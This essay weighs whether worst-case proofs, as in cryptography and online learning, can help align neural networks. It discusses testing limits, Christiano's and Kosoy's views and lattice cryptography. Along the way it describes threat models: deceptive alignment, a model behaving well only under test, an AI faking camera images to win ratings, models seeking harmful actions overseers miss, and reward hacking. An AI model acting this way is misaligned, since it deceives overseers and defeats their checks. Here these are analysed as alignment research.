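# Are worst-case guarantees from theoretical computer science worth pursuing for aligning deep learning systems?

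## What is a worst-case guarantee, and what would it say about an AI system?

A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that holds for every case in a stated class, including those an opponent chooses. Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and with what resources, has produced many. For example, a sorting routine finishes within a known number of steps on any list, and an encryption scheme keeps a message secret from any eavesdropper with limited computing power, provided that a mathematical problem is as hard as experts believe. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, want such guarantees for neural networks, mainly because one failure of a very capable system could be irreversible. Others answer that these theorems rarely apply to the networks that training produces.

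### Neural networks and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The developer runs the network on examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After very many steps, the network usually performs well on the training examples. Theorists did not expect this to work as well as it does, and Roughgarden (2020) describes two puzzles in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*. Training usually succeeds even though researchers used to dismiss minimising such a loss as intractable. The networks also do well on new inputs, even though a network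 with more weights than training examples could simply memorise the examples. The developer ends up with a function that scored well on a sample, but without a written description of what it does on other inputs.

Distribution shift and deceptive alignment are two reasons a model that does well in tests may fail elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives later, as when an assistant trained on English customer complaints starts to receive legal questions in Polish. Deceptive alignment is a more specific worry, in which a model has different aims from those its developers intended but behaves well in training and tests because it is being trained or tested. It would therefore pass any test it could recognise as one.

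### What a guarantee ranges over

Worst-case analysis, in Roughgarden's definition, summarises an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. Sorting is the textbook example. MergeSort takes time proportional to $n \log n$ on a list of $n$ items, whatever their order. InsertionSort takes time proportional to $n$ if the list is already in order, but $n^2$ in general. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, MergeSort takes about 20 million steps, while InsertionSort takes between a million and a trillion. MergeSort is therefore the better algorithm by the worst-case measure.

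An average-case guarantee describes an algorithm's mean performance over a stated probability distribution of inputs, rather than its performance on the worst input. The two can differ greatly. No known algorithm quickly decides, for every pair of graphs (sets of points joined by lines), whether the two are the same up to relabelling, yet *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that almost all pairs are easy. An average-case guarantee depends on the chosen distribution, and Roughgarden's companion chapter *Distributional Analysis* (2020) recommends the approach where people understand that distribution well, for instance through plenty of recent and representative data. A worst-case guarantee rests on a pessimistic view of the inputs, which Roughgarden calls the "Murphy's Law" data model and finds "rather paranoid" outside security applications. Much of the dispute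 over alignment is about whether an advanced AI system should be treated as a security application.

A high-probability statement falls between the two and holds except with some small, stated probability. What it guarantees depends on where the randomness comes from, such as the sampling of the training data or random choices inside the algorithm.

Worst-case guarantees can also cover every case of something other than inputs. In online learning, where data arrive one item at a time, they cover every sequence of data. In cryptography, they cover every opponent with feasible computing power, and they usually depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. A theorem about agents may cover every environment in some class. The most ambitious guarantees would cover every network that a training procedure might produce. That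 is a much larger claim than a certificate, which is a checkable proof that one network has a property on a stated set of inputs.

Most real theorems mix these. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced, is a good example. A learner receives $m$ labelled examples, each drawn independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and outputs a rule $h$ that should agree with the true rule $f$. A PAC guarantee is the statement that, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and every true rule $f$ in a known class,

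$$\Pr_{\text{examples}}\Big[\,\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The $\delta$ allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative, and the $\varepsilon$ allows for errors on rare cases missing from those examples. So the guarantee is worst-case over distributions and rules, high-probability over the training examples, and average-case over the inputs the learned rule has to handle. The average-case part is the weakness for safety. Suppose a filter for requests to write malware is guaranteed to have an error rate of at most one in a thousand. If fewer than one in a thousand requests are for malware, the filter could let them all through and still meet the guarantee.

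The theorem also assumes that examples in training and in use come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates why this assumption is needed with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The theorem covers any habitat, as long as the animal applies what it learned in the same habitat where it learned it.

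Regret drops the distribution altogether. It measures how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed strategy in a comparison class. If the learner chooses $x_t$ in round $t$ and pays a loss $\ell_t(x_t)$, then after $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

The payoffs may follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designs to make the learner do badly. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof that no deterministic learner with a finite set of actions can succeed against such an opponent. The opponent works out which action the learner is about to take, then gives that action a payoff of zero and every other action the maximum payoff. An algorithm that instead picks actions at random, with probabilities that rise with their past payoffs, has an expected regret per round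 of at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ over $T$ rounds, for $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 0.03. But in Hartline's setting an action affects only the current round, so there are no traps, meaning mistakes from which the learner cannot recover. A system that acts in the real world has no assurance that it will avoid traps.

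### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has a specification (the formal statement of the property), a class of adversary (an imagined opponent who picks the hardest case the theorem allows), a set of assumptions, and a bound. The guessing game that opens *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) is one of the simplest examples that shows all four. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 and the learner tries to guess it. The learner's loss is the squared difference between the guess and the number. The learner guesses 0.5 in the first round and the average of all previous numbers in each later round.

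The specification is low regret, meaning that the learner's total loss should stay close to that of the best single guess chosen in hindsight. The adversary can be anyone, even someone who picks each number after seeing the learner's guess. The guarantee assumes only that the numbers stay between 0 and 1, that the learner sees each number after guessing, and that the loss is the squared difference between the two. Under these assumptions, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most $4+4\ln T$.

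The proof uses the fact that the best guess with hindsight is the average of all the numbers. In round $t$, one new number shifts the running average by at most $2/t$, so guessing the old average instead of the new one increases the loss by at most $4/t$. These increases sum to at most $4(1+\ln T)$ over $T$ rounds, and a separate lemma shows that a learner who always had the new average would do at least as well as the best fixed guess.

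After a million rounds the bound is about 59, or 0.00006 per round, which is excellent. After ten rounds it is about 13, although the learner cannot lose more than 1 per round, or 10 in all. A bound that is true but too weak to be informative is called vacuous. This one stops being vacuous at the fifteenth round.

The specification and the assumptions deserve the same suspicion. Low regret only requires a learner to do almost as well as the best fixed guess. If the adversary alternates between 0 and 1, that guess is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 in every round, so a learner can meet the specification and still do about that badly. The guarantee also depends on which guesses are allowed. Orabona's learner is deterministic, and Hartline's argument rules out deterministic learners. The two results are compatible because Orabona's learner can hedge by guessing a number in the middle,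 while Hartline's has to choose one action from a list.

Suppose an AI assistant's instructions contain a secret password. A worst-case guarantee might state that, for every user message of up to a thousand words, the assistant's reply never contains the password, provided that the surrounding software works as described. The bound is zero leaks, and a simple filter on the output achieves it. A user could still get the password by asking for it spelled backwards, and the proof would remain correct because the specification covers only the password as written. Nobody has a specification that comes even this close to capturing a property such as "the assistant does not mislead its user".

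### What testing can certify

Testing, the usual alternative to proof, also provides a guarantee. Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a developer runs $N$ independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^N$, which for small $p$ is close to $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN=\ln 20\approx 3$. So after $N$ tests without a failure, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/N$, because if the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

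A thousand clean tests therefore certify a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Certifying a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tests, which would take 95 years at one per second. Parallel computers shorten that, but someone or something still has to judge each output.

Whether a system needs a failure rate that low depends on how many people use it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure rate, a first approximation that treats queries as independent. Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million daily queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that queries after release often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude, so testing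 can miss failures that will occur in deployment, even if the two kinds of query are otherwise alike.

In practice, developers find failures, fix them and continue testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) presents an algorithm for this setting. It bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that no earlier session showed, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, provided that the tests come from the distribution the system will face in use. An extension covers tests from a different distribution, but only when the difference between the two distributions is known.

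That proviso matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some problems may appear only in real use, so evaluation before release is inadequate for them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on conditions that the test record does not contain. They consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. In testing, it failed all ten attempts at each milestone. The aim is to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test record supports this certification for campaigns of up to 169 attempts, or up to 185 by a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports it only for campaigns of up to ten attempts.

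All these figures also assume that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The audit does not test this assumption, as the paper states, and an assumption about average success rates cannot replace it. Suppose all of an agent's attempts succeed together or fail together, depending on a hidden condition that holds in one campaign out of ten. Each milestone then shows a success rate of 10%. Independent attempts would pass two milestones in a row 1% of the time, but this agent does so 10% of the time. In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, the hidden condition is that the agent is not being tested. That condition is false in every test, so even three billion clean results would not show what the agent does when it is true.

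A more ordinary reason that tests can fail to predict behavior in use is that an opponent searches for inputs instead of drawing them at random. There are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. If one in a billion of them caused a failure, random testing would hardly ever find one, but a determined user would have about $10^{85}$ to look for. Ruling out every failure requires an argument that covers all the prompts at once.

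### Four questions to ask of any result

A theorem can be correct and still be of no use to someone who builds AI systems. Four questions help to tell the difference.

1. Is there a formal statement of the property? "The reply never contains this password" is one. "The assistant is honest" is not, and a proof needs something exact to prove.
2. Do the assumptions hold for trained networks? Independent examples, a fixed distribution and actions without lasting consequences are all reasonable in a textbook. Each may be false of a language model at work.
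3. Is the bound informative at realistic scale? The guessing game fails here at ten rounds and passes easily at a million, so the numbers have to go into the formula.
4. Has the result changed what anyone builds? This can happen even when the answer to the third question is no. Roughgarden thinks worst-case analysis often poor at predicting how algorithms perform, yet he credits the pursuit of better worst-case bounds with thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful in practice.

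## Why would anyone want worst-case guarantees for alignment?

Progress in AI alignment has been almost entirely empirical. Researchers try a method, see whether it works and publish the results, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025). People who also want guarantees have several reasons, some of which justify only something weaker than a proof.

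### One failure may be too many

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, set out the basic argument in 2018. A powerful system that fails badly may do irreversible damage before anyone can step in. So besides performing well on average on the training distribution, the system must avoid failing too badly on unfamiliar inputs and in rare cases.

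A system that makes many decisions is likely to avoid disaster only if each decision is very unlikely to cause one. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions, and each independently has a chance $p$ of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is about $e^{-10^9p}$. If $p$ is one in a billion, that chance is only 37%. For a 99% chance, $p$ has to be about one in a hundred billion, and certifying a rate that low by testing would take about 300 billion tests without a disaster.

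Christiano wanted to rule out only malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. He did not include mere incompetence, such as a translation program garbling a rare idiom.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If so, nobody can learn by trial and error how to make such a system safe. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, is less worried. AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, reports that he is more confident than MIRI that researchers will fix problems as they come up, and less confident that anyone can write safety proofs.

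The usual argument for Shah's position is that smaller failures with the same cause will come before a catastrophic one. A system that works against its developers must first have learned that doing so is to its advantage, and the developers could notice this. The usual reply is that a system can pursue a goal that is only close to the intended one, behave well while it is weak, and diverge once it is capable enough to exploit the difference. Developers may also fix the failures they see without fixing the cause. Evidence from today's systems alone can't settle this disagreement. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand a very low failure rate, but it makes proof necessary only if dangerous failures come without a warning that we could survive.

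### Three ways to look for the worst case

Christiano named adversarial training, verification and interpretability as three approaches. He thought all three were much more likely to work if the overseer is smarter than the model and can recognise a malign output. The overseer could be a group of people with AI assistants.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on the inputs it finds. But the search always stops at some point. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so the tenth takes 17 minutes, the twenty-fifth about a year and the thirty-fifth about a thousand years. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the adversary never found. Researchers have since tried adversarial training on a language model, but a search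 that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist.

Verification means finding a certificate that no input makes the model misbehave. The simplest certificate would check every input, but it would be far too long. Giving extra powers to the adversary who chooses the input can shorten it. For example, suppose the adversary wants to make $x-x$ as large as possible, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. If the adversary may pick a different number for each occurrence of $x$, the result can reach 1 but no higher. This bound takes one line to prove, and it also holds for the original expression, where the two numbers are the same. But the true value is always 0, so if safety required a value below 0.5, the bound would not be enough to prove the expression safe, even though it is.

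Christiano argues that researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to look for the machinery behind a malign failure. Gradient descent makes a network intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data, so a part that does nothing on that data cannot have become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that was already active in training. He compared this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans cooperate in every test, and the aliens would have to look inside their heads to see that they do so because they expect to die otherwise.

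One reader objected that interpretability improves safety but does not guarantee it, because no one can be sure that the tools show every failure in a form people understand. Christiano had a related worry that if developers keep training away the failures they can see, only hidden failures may remain. He thought all three approaches were very difficult, but saw no decisive obstacle in any of them.

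### Assuming the worst about what networks learn

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano uses worst-case thinking to choose research ideas. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals for preventing this depend on unknown facts, such as how networks generalise and how they change as they grow. He wants an algorithm that works however those facts turn out, so he discards a proposal as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or needs too many resources to compete with ordinary training.

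A simple form of training on human feedback fails this test. An AI system learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. In Christiano's story, the system comes to understand the world better than the raters do. One possible plan is then to gather resources in ways no rater would notice and use them to show the cameras a convincing fake scene. The fake can look better than any real future, so the system picks that plan. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejected the algorithm because nothing he knew ruled the story out.

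The stories also have to withstand scrutiny. In one, a network predicts the world by simulating its atoms, which leaves people no way to connect its model with anything they care about. This story is inconsistent, because the computer is part of the world and cannot simulate itself in such detail. But a network that merely reasoned in unfamiliar terms would cause the same problem, so Christiano kept a weaker version of the story.

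One advantage of the method is speed, because thinking of a single way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. But the method does not produce a worst-case guarantee. Christiano hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure, but he did not expect a literal proof of safety. He compared this to early cryptography, when researchers did not yet have exact definitions of secrecy and instead told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret. He conceded that nobody can write down the whole world the way a theorist can write down a whole graph on which they suspect an algorithm fails.

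Christiano originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and said that nobody could yet sketch code that avoids it. Christiano changed the wording and compared such misalignment to opening a compressed file with insecure software and having it install a program that records every keystroke. Flaws of this kind are common, but the outcome is so unlike the intended one that correct code should prevent it in every case. The comparison explains why he thought a worst-case solution was possible, but it is weaker as evidence, because programmers know roughly what correct code for opening a file looks like, and nobody knows the equivalent for training a neural network.

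ARC uses this method and acknowledges that it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, suggests that this drawback could be very serious. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who develops mathematical theories of AI, explained why in an interview with Will Petillo. Theorems show that on some data no feasible algorithm finds the right network, even when a network that fits perfectly exists. Someone who applied Christiano's rule to learning algorithms would therefore have discarded gradient descent. Gradient descent works anyway, presumably because real data have some helpful structure that nobody has managed to describe. Christiano's method allows assumptions about the world, but only ones that someone can state.

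### Who is choosing the worst case?

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, noticed in 2021 that he had been confusing two arguments. He wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* to separate people's reasons for assuming the worst. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
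|---|---|
| An intelligent opponent is choosing | Such actions are rare, but the opponent is looking for them |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | The bad outcome is likely, so the dispute is about the odds |
| The aim is a general solution | A solution to the hard case also works in easier ones |
| Effort matters most in worlds that are worse than expected | The scenario is unlikely, but work on it makes the most difference |
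| Many small risks add up | Each one is unlikely, but together they are worth preventing |

The third reason comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption works everywhere. The last reason is that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk. Shlegeris guesses that there are about a hundred scenarios as plausible as a terrorist infiltrating the team that labels the training data. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%.

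He had confused the first two arguments in the table. Suppose a training run could produce any of a thousand models, ten of which are dangerous. If the run in effect picks one at random, the risk is 1%, and ruling out five of the ten halves it. Now suppose the run has produced a dangerous model, and ten of its thousand possible actions would do great harm without its overseers noticing. The model will look for one of those ten, and it needs only one, so ruling out five hardly helps. Shlegeris's point is that gradient descent "isn't trying to kill you", whereas a misaligned model might be. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are among its possible results, not on whether any exist.

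This weakens the case for the most ambitious guarantees, which cover every network a training procedure might produce. A high-probability statement about training would be enough. But worst-case reasoning is still appropriate for the actions of a model that may already be misaligned.

Nobody knows how common dangerous models are. Shlegeris cites Hubinger and colleagues, who argued that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. However, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned".

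One reply to Shlegeris is that training, though not malicious, selects for whatever passes its tests. Suppose that out of a thousand candidate models, 900 are aligned, 90 are misaligned in ways the tests detect, and ten are misaligned but behave well in every test. Rejecting the 90 cuts the share of misaligned models from 10% to about 1%, but repeating the tests cannot reduce it further, because the remaining misaligned models pass them all. Training against the tests could make matters worse by turning some of the 90 into models that behave well only in tests. Developers have often seen training produce systems that exploit flaws in their scoring instead of doing the intended task.

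Even given this reply, gradient descent is not an adversary, so Shlegeris's distinction still holds. But the reply does imply that the number of dangerous models that tests catch is weak evidence of how many they miss.

### Trends can end without warning

Kosoy argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. Someone who cools water from 20°C to 1°C will record slow, smooth changes and couldn't predict from those measurements alone that it freezes at 0°C. AI systems could go through similar transitions as they become more capable. Developers could also switch to a different kind of algorithm, to which the old measurements no longer apply. They could correct their predictions after such a change, but by then it may be too late.

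Aaronson similarly fears that methods with only empirical support will stop working when they are most needed. He describes alignment as a problem of distribution shift, and points out that there are hardly any theorems about what a model does on prompts unlike the ones it was trained on.

Shah has questioned whether extrapolation needs mathematics. In the comments on an essay by Christiano about the meaning of alignment, he pointed out to Kosoy that programmers rarely prove their code correct and still handle new problems well. Kosoy answered that the need for theory grows with the stakes and with how unusual the project is. For example, engineers who send a spaceship to Mars test its modules on Earth, but they need theory to know what those tests imply about Mars.

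Kosoy is right that a trend alone cannot rule out a sudden change. But her argument supports theory in general rather than worst-case guarantees in particular, since a theory of average behaviour could also predict when water freezes. She also acknowledges that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning works. For now, a developer who distrusts the trends has no theorem to use instead. Kosoy hopes that a theory of deep learning will emerge and connect with her own theory of agents, or that her theory will lead to new algorithms that people understand better. A third possibility is that developers will build practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs. Short of full proofs, she would accept conjectures backed by strong evidence, like those cryptographers rely on.

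### Can a proof survive contact with the world?

In the exchange with Kosoy, Shah objected mainly to safety guarantees, not to theory as such. He imagined an engineer who assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some value $K$ and proves that the bridge will not collapse. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, in which small pushes timed to the bridge's natural swing build up. Shah concluded that, in a complicated environment, people either fail to prove anything or prove something from false assumptions.

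Kosoy replied that a proof covering all forces below $K$ already covers resonance, because resonance needs no force above $K$. The engineer does not have to think of resonance in advance, since it follows from the equations of motion.

A simple model shows what each of them has right. Let $x$ be the displacement of a bridge with mass $m$, damping $c$ and stiffness $k$ under an outside force $F(t)$:

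$$m\ddot{x}+c\dot{x}+kx=F(t).$$

A steady force $K$ displaces the bridge by $K/k$. A force that never exceeds $K$ but oscillates at the bridge's natural frequency eventually produces swings of size

$$\frac{K}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{2\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{c}{2\sqrt{mk}}.$$

With a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 1%, this is 50 times the steady displacement. Suppose the bridge can bear only ten times the steady displacement. An engineer who considers only steady loads can prove the bridge safe, and it may still fall, as Shah feared. If the engineer instead tries to prove it safe for every force that stays below $K$, the proof will fail, and the failure will show that the bridge needs more damping. Shah's argument leaves out that failing to prove something is sometimes useful.

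The defence works for bridges because engineers have reliable equations of motion. Nobody has anything similar for an AI system and the people who use it. Shah added that a proof can use only assumptions that can be stated mathematically, whereas informal arguments can use assumptions such as "a human thinking for a day is safe". Kosoy thought that even this assumption could be stated mathematically. Suppose a theorem shows that a certain kind of network can learn any function in some class. If the function that describes a person's thinking for a day belongs to that class, and is safe in some formal sense, then a network trained to imitate that person is safe too. Shah expected any such argument to need at least one implausible assumption.

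A theorem can be useful even when its assumptions are false. *Why Theorems?* gives the example of a proof that some software is corrigible (accepts correction) in a world that follows Newton's physics. Such a proof could be strong evidence about the real world, where quantum physics applies. Physicists know where Newton's laws are accurate and roughly how large the errors are. Kosoy proposes doing the same for AI by working out how far each assumption can fail before the conclusion does, then using outside knowledge to check that the real error is smaller. This is sound in principle, but it requires an estimate of the error, and nobody knows how to get one for a claim about how a person thinks. One critic of *Why Theorems?* doubts that any list of assumptions will be complete, and would rather steer AI towards development in repeated steps, with corrections along the way.

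### Who can write the specification?

A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves. One reader of Christiano's 2018 argument thought this was a likely deal-breaker for verification, since nobody can write down a good specification of what people want from an AI system. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about applying famous theorems of complexity theory to alignment, because those theorems assume that the claim is already in mathematical form. He suggests that most of the difficulty, "like, 90% of the problem", may lie in formalizing the claim that an AI system will behave well and follow its user's wishes.

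Christiano anticipated the objection and suggested using a model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be slow, because developers would use it only to verify a faster one, not in the finished product. They could build a trustworthy model of the overseer by starting with a weak system on a narrow range of questions, then using each verified system to help build the next overseer. Every later step would depend on the first, and he did not consider the idea satisfactory on its own.

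Another difficulty is how often verification would have to consult the specification. The reader suspected that it would be far more often than in training, and that the ratio would get worse as the environment became more complex. Christiano replied that this need not be so when the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. For example, a randomly initialised network might already have the property, and training would only have to preserve it. He may be right about such cases, but nobody has shown that avoiding malign behaviour is one of them.

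A more modest answer is to specify less. A developer does not need to define good behaviour to prove that a password never appears in a reply, or that a learning algorithm's errors stay below some limit. This answer is sound, and it explains why most existing guarantees cover narrow properties. But it gives up the original goal, because even many such proofs together do not show that a system has no malign aims.

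Kosoy wants the theory to produce a rigorous definition of what it means for an agent to be aligned, and then algorithms that provably satisfy it. The history of cryptography makes this a reasonable hope, though early cryptographers had an easier concept to define. Shah said he would change his mind if there were a mathematical definition of safety that captured the idea without "passing the buck" to some other undefined notion. He thought existing attempts made some progress but still assumed too much, such as a well-specified set of hypotheses about what people want.

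Even a good definition could contain mistakes, and only people can check whether it matches what they mean. Still, it would give them much less to check than a whole AI system. However, developers might have to restrict the system's design to make a proof possible, which could leave it less capable than its competitors.

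## How well has worst-case theory served cryptography and online algorithms?

Christiano and Kosoy both point to cryptography as a field that turned vague ideas about safety into exact definitions and proofs. Cryptographers have published security proofs since the early 1980s, and attackers have tested the proven systems ever since. Research on online algorithms, which make decisions before receiving all their input, has a record of similar length. Some of the methods used to train today's neural networks come from that research.

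### What a security proof proves

A cryptographic proof starts from a definition of security, usually in the form of a game. In one such game, an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. The definition covers every strategy such an attacker could use, including those nobody has thought of yet.

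The proof is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some other problem that experts believe is hard. A simple example is the encryption scheme that Oded Regev published in 2005, which relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. All arithmetic is modulo some number $q$, so only remainders after division by $q$ count. If the secret solution is $(3,5)$ and $q$ is 17, one of the equations could be $2x+4y\approx 10$. The exact value is 26, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the right-hand side is off by 1. If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them by the elimination method taught in school. With errors, elimination adds the errors together until they are too large to recover the answer.

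The secret solution is the private key, and a long list of approximate equations is the public key. To encrypt a single bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations and, if the bit is 1, also adds $q/2$ to the right-hand side. The receiver substitutes the secret solution into the left-hand side and reads the bit as 0 if the two sides nearly agree, or 1 if they differ by about $q/2$.

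Suppose an attacker can guess the bit correctly 60% of the time. Anyone could use this attacker to find out whether a list of equations has a hidden solution or random right-hand sides. They would encrypt random bits with the list as the public key and count the attacker's correct guesses. The attacker would be right 60% of the time if there is a hidden solution, but only 50% of the time if the right-hand sides are random, because their sum is then random too and hides the bit. A few hundred trials are enough to detect the difference. So if nobody can feasibly tell the two kinds of list apart, no such attacker exists.

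### From the hardest lattices to random ones

Keys have to be random, so cryptographers need a problem that is hard in almost every random instance, not just in the worst case. Random pairs of graphs, for example, would make insecure keys, because almost all of them are easy to compare.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai linked worst-case and average-case hardness for lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all whole-number combinations of a few basis vectors. Finding short lattice vectors from long basis vectors alone appears to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Ajtai also considered a random problem, called Short Integer Solution in *Advanced Topics in Cryptography* (Vaikuntanathan and Park, 2015). The task is to multiply each vector in a given random list by a small whole number, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero modulo $q$. Ajtai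 proved that anyone who can efficiently solve random instances of this problem can also find fairly short vectors in every lattice.

The proof converts an arbitrary lattice into random instances. It starts from the long basis vectors and picks many random points, each a small random offset from some lattice point. If these offsets vary enough, the points' positions within the lattice's repeating cell are spread evenly for any lattice. After rounding, the positions form a random instance for the solver. The solver returns coefficients that make the positions cancel, and the remaining offsets and rounding errors add up to a lattice vector shorter than those at the start. Repeating this with the new vectors shortens them further, until they are within a known factor of the shortest possible.

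*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024), the current version of Regev's paper, similarly proves that an efficient solution to LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Cryptographers have also found a reduction without the quantum step for some variants of these problems. The designer of a lattice scheme therefore doesn't need to know which lattices are hard, because random keys are hard to break if any lattices are.

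Lattice cryptography is now in everyday use. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two lattice standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) specifies ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies ML-DSA, a method for signing messages. Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles traffic for many websites, reports that over 65% of the human traffic it receives now uses post-quantum encryption. Daffron reports in *Future-Proofing the Internet* (2026) that Akamai, another such company, completed its switch in August 2026 and saw more than 450 million post-quantum connections in the first two minutes. The security of ML-KEM depends on a more structured version of LWE, and Alagic, Dang and Moody, who worked on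 the standard, claim only that it is "believed to be secure".

### Where security proofs go wrong

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised security proofs since 2004. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they call the phrase "provable security" an oxymoron. They collected cases in which each part of a security proof failed: the description of the protocol, the definition of the attacker, the assumptions and the reduction itself.

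The security proof for Bluetooth pairing relied on a faulty description of the protocol. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and both use these points to compute a shared key. Both screens then show a six-digit number so the owner can check that nobody has interfered. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. A point has two coordinates, but the six-digit number depends only on the first. An attacker between the devices can replace the second coordinate with zero, and in a quarter of cases both devices then compute the key 0. Lindell's proof treated each point as indivisible, so the version of the protocol in his proof would have detected the change.

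Attacks on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, have repeatedly exploited details that security analyses left out or assumed away. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its encryption method was secure, but his model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length. Two years later, researchers used padding to recover parts of messages by sending altered messages and observing how the server rejected them. A new version of TLS in 2006 removed most of the timing differences behind this attack. In 2011 another team proved that version secure, provided that an attacker could not tell why a message was rejected. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson showed that an attacker could tell, using the small timing difference that remained. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped the method. Researchers analysed TLS 1.3 with the help of automated tools, but in 2019 Drucker and Gueron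 found an attack that the researchers' models had missed.

None of these attacks contradicted a theorem. But users of Bluetooth and TLS needed protection from real attackers, and the theorems covered only the attackers in the model.

Even a proof with the right model can be useless if its reduction is too loose. A reduction turns a successful attack into a solution to the hard problem, but the solution may take far longer than the attack. Cryptographers call the ratio of the two running times, adjusted for the chances of success, the tightness gap. If the hard problem takes $2^{128}$ operations and the gap is $2^{40}$, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least $2^{88}$ operations.

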